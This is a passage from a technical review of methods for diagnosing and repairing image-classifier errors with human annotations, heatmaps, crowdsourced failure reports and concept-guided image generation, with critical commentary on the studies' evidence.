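Using the feature list and the photographs together could explain more than using either alone. The list linked red to the pine grosbeak. When participants looked at the one goldfinch misclassified as a grosbeak, they noticed that the brightness of the photograph made part of the bird look red. They couldn't have learned this from the list, which had no feature for brightness.

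All but one participant preferred heatmaps to words, because they could take in several pictures at a glance. The words helped people who didn't know which parts of a bird mattered. The list of words was also a quick way to find cues unrelated to birds, such as "water" or "cactus". This is valuable for the mergansers, where the predictions were correct and so nobody had a reason to look for faults. Few participants thought of such hidden faults without prompting.

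Some participants compared two queries that differed by one feature to see how much that feature affected the predictions. The interface offered queries as a substitute for "what if" questions because a tool for editing pictures would have been complicated to build. But a query only selects existing photographs, so this comparison can be confounded in the way described earlier.

Other mistakes came from reading too much into a few pictures. One participant decided early on that the classifier depended too much on colour, found pictures of several species that seemed to support this, and did not investigate further. Others assumed that the heatmap highlighted good features in correctly classified pictures and bad features in misclassified ones. Features that appeared in very few pictures also misled people.

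Participants liked feature lists calculated for just the two species whose confusion they were investigating. Such a list can give a high score to a feature that separates those two species but matters little among all ten. Only one participant recognised this problem, and they then worried so much about causing new errors elsewhere that the interface was of little use to them.

The interface encouraged people to confuse association with reliance. It labelled one of its scores as the percentage of times a feature was "used by the model", but the score measured how often annotators had named the feature in a bright area. Only four of the 18 participants questioned whether the names reflected what the classifier responded to. Two asked how the software produced the heatmaps, and nobody considered that the bright areas might contain noise. Balayn and colleagues recommend that future tools display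 warnings. That seems the least such tools should do, and relabelling the score "named in the highlighted area" would be just as easy.

### How practitioners work without a feature table

The interviews in *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) show what a tool for finding and correcting classifier faults would have to change. The 18 interviewees, who all had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, discussed an imaginary classifier that names rooms for blind people. It was trained on photographs from the web, but its users would take theirs at home, often with less light and less care.

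Most participants guessed at a cause, changed the data or the settings, and retrained the classifier to see whether it improved. Only three tested their guess in another way. One proposed covering the non-white parts of a picture to see whether the classifier became more confident that the picture showed a kitchen. A test like this is usually quicker than retraining.

The practitioners used almost no explanations other than heatmaps. Several checked them only at the end, or showed them to clients to explain why a model worked. Many overlooked that a model can make a correct prediction from the wrong feature, and some didn't regard this as a fault. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." But high accuracy can come from the wrong feature, as when Soilis's classifiers reached 99% on stamped pedestrian pictures by relying on the stamps.

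A few participants wanted an automatic summary of the objects and other visual elements across many pictures, which is close to what a feature table provides. Such a table would probably help them most with classes the classifier handles well, because their usual methods start from its errors.

### Asking people why a classifier failed

A feature table needs annotators to describe successes as well as failures. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, collected descriptions of failures only. They trained a convolutional network to detect whether people in portraits were wearing glasses, and it was over 99% accurate. They showed its mistakes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a sentence about why they thought the classifier had failed. Each worker described three pictures for one dollar, so the 163 reports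 would have cost about 54 dollars before fees, far less than annotating 300 heatmaps.

A program called Deblinder extracted key phrases from the reports and arranged them on a map, with similar phrases close together. Ten practitioners, eight of them PhD candidates, used it to form hypotheses about the classifier's weaknesses. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. They all read the same reports, so their agreement shows that the program makes common complaints easy to find, but it is weaker evidence that the complaints are right.

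Cabrera and colleagues explain why the reports can mislead. The classifier may label most people with clear frames correctly, but nobody reports the successes. The misclassified people with clear frames may also have worn their glasses low on the nose, which may be the real cause of the errors. SECA avoids some of this guesswork by hiding the predicted label from annotators.

Deblinder gives developers two ways to check a suspected fault. They can search for new pictures that fit its description and run the classifier on them, which supplies the missing examples of correct predictions. They can also edit a picture, for instance by darkening clear frames, and see whether the prediction changes, which directly tests whether the classifier relies on the edited feature.

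The researchers also tested whether they could use the hypotheses to improve the classifier. They collected 673 new pictures, with and without glasses, that featured clear frames or covered faces. For comparison, they gave a control classifier 644 new pictures from the web without this focus, and a baseline classifier 600 more from the original collection. They repeated the training with different amounts of original data and measured F1, which combines precision and recall.

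The classifier trained on the targeted pictures beat both others at almost every size of the original dataset. This is fairly good evidence that the targeting helped, because the control classifier was also given new pictures from the web. Those pictures helped somewhat too, since the control classifier beat the baseline. The targeted classifier's advantage shrank as the original data grew to tens of thousands of pictures and the new ones made up only 1–2% of the total. The experiment shows that people's descriptions can guide a search for useful training pictures, even if they don't identify the exact cause of each mistake.

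### Repairing a classifier with named concepts

The 2022 interface study suggested corrections but left carrying them out to future work. Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026) make such corrections in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, using a method called AACA. As in SECA, people first look at heatmaps and name what they see, but AACA ends by retraining the classifier.

In one example, a classifier labelled an art studio "museum", and the heatmap highlighted a leather bag. The annotator named the bag as the "confounded" concept, which misled the classifier, and a camera as the "valid" concept, which it should have used. AACA collects such answers for each class and keeps the ten most common concepts of each kind. It then prompts an image generator for pictures such as an art studio containing a camera.

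Not all of these pictures go into the training data. AACA ranks them by

priority = λ · (classifier's uncertainty) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to confounded concepts),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A picture ranks high if the classifier finds it difficult and it doesn't resemble the leather bag or the other confounded concepts. The researchers add the top pictures to the original data and train the classifier again.

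They tested AACA on 12 kinds of indoor scene from Places365, a large public collection, using a vision transformer and crowd workers' annotations of 240 images. These are the accuracies after adding 1,500 pictures:

| Added pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.75% |
| Retrieved, chosen at random | 85.72% |
| Retrieved, chosen by similarity | 87.11% |
| Retrieved, chosen by active learning | 88.08% |
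| Generated directly | 86.36% |
| Generated by an existing tailored method | 86.83% |
| Generated from concepts listed by GPT-4 | 87.42% |
| Generated from human concepts, without selection | 86.44% |
| Generated from human concepts, with selection | 89.92% |

The full method gained 3.17 percentage points, the best result in the comparison. Selected pictures also gave the best results when 1,000 or 2,000 were added, though active learning did slightly better with 500. With two other image generators, AACA reached 88.52% and 89.08%.

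Almost all of the gain came from how the pictures were selected. Adding 1,500 unselected pictures made the classifier slightly worse than adding none. The selection uses the confounded concepts the annotators identified, so their work may well have contributed, but it also favours pictures the classifier is unsure about. Active learning also favours such pictures, and it did second best without any named concepts. Setting λ to 1, which removes the confounded concepts from the formula, would show how much selecting by uncertainty achieves alone.

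Chai and colleagues conclude that people are still crucial because the full method beat GPT-4's concepts by 2.5 points. However, they don't mention a selection step in the GPT-4 test. If there was none, the fair comparison is with unselected pictures from human concepts, which scored a point lower than GPT-4's with 1,500 pictures, higher with 1,000, and the same with 500. Another result in the paper gives 87.58% for what seems to be the same human condition with 1,500 pictures, which would make the two about level there too. GPT-4 also had to list concepts from the name of each scene. A current model that could see the heatmaps would be a stronger competitor.

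Differences of a point or so may not mean much. As the number of randomly retrieved pictures added grew from 500 to 2,000, accuracy went from 86.92% to 84.39%, then to 85.72% and 84.66%, and some of that movement is probably chance.

The researchers also compared how often common objects appeared in the training and validation pictures. The difference between the two fell from 0.153 to 0.084 after the additions, on a measure where 0 means identical. Twenty crowd workers rated the relevance of the concepts in the new training data at 3.52 out of 5, up from 3.06. Both results measure the pictures, not what the classifier learned from them. A camera is an odd sign of an art studio, and generating many art studios with cameras adds a new regularity to the training data, as an experimenter does when planting a bias. The classifier might start to label any room with a camera as an art studio.

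### When a wrong explanation still helps

Users can find an explanation useful even if it is wrong about the classifier. One common test is whether the explanation helps people predict the classifier's answers. In *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) developed a procedure for collecting concepts and tested the resulting explanations in crowdsourced experiments. People estimated a model's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts. This result fits SECA's advice to annotate finely and merge columns afterwards, but it doesn't show that the model uses those concepts.

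The invented pedestrian classifier from earlier, which checks only for a face, shows why. Suppose a ranking leads someone to believe that it uses hair length. They would guess "female" for everyone with long hair and "male" for everyone else, and would be right for 150 of the 200 pictures, or 75%. To expose the mistake, the test would need more pictures in which hair length and face visibility suggest different answers, such as people with short hair seen from behind.

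A repair can also work for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer believes the same ranking and collects photographs of women with short hair. Many will show the women from the front, so the classifier can no longer use a visible face to predict that someone is a man. Accuracy improves, and the developer wrongly concludes that hair length was the problem.

A fairer study would secretly give some practitioners a feature table from a different classifier. If they found as many "faults" and felt as sure of them as the others did, the benefit would come from looking carefully at the pictures or from their own expectations. Testing a repair requires checking the feature as well as accuracy. For the gila woodpeckers, a developer could paint out the cactus before and after retraining and see whether the prediction still changes.
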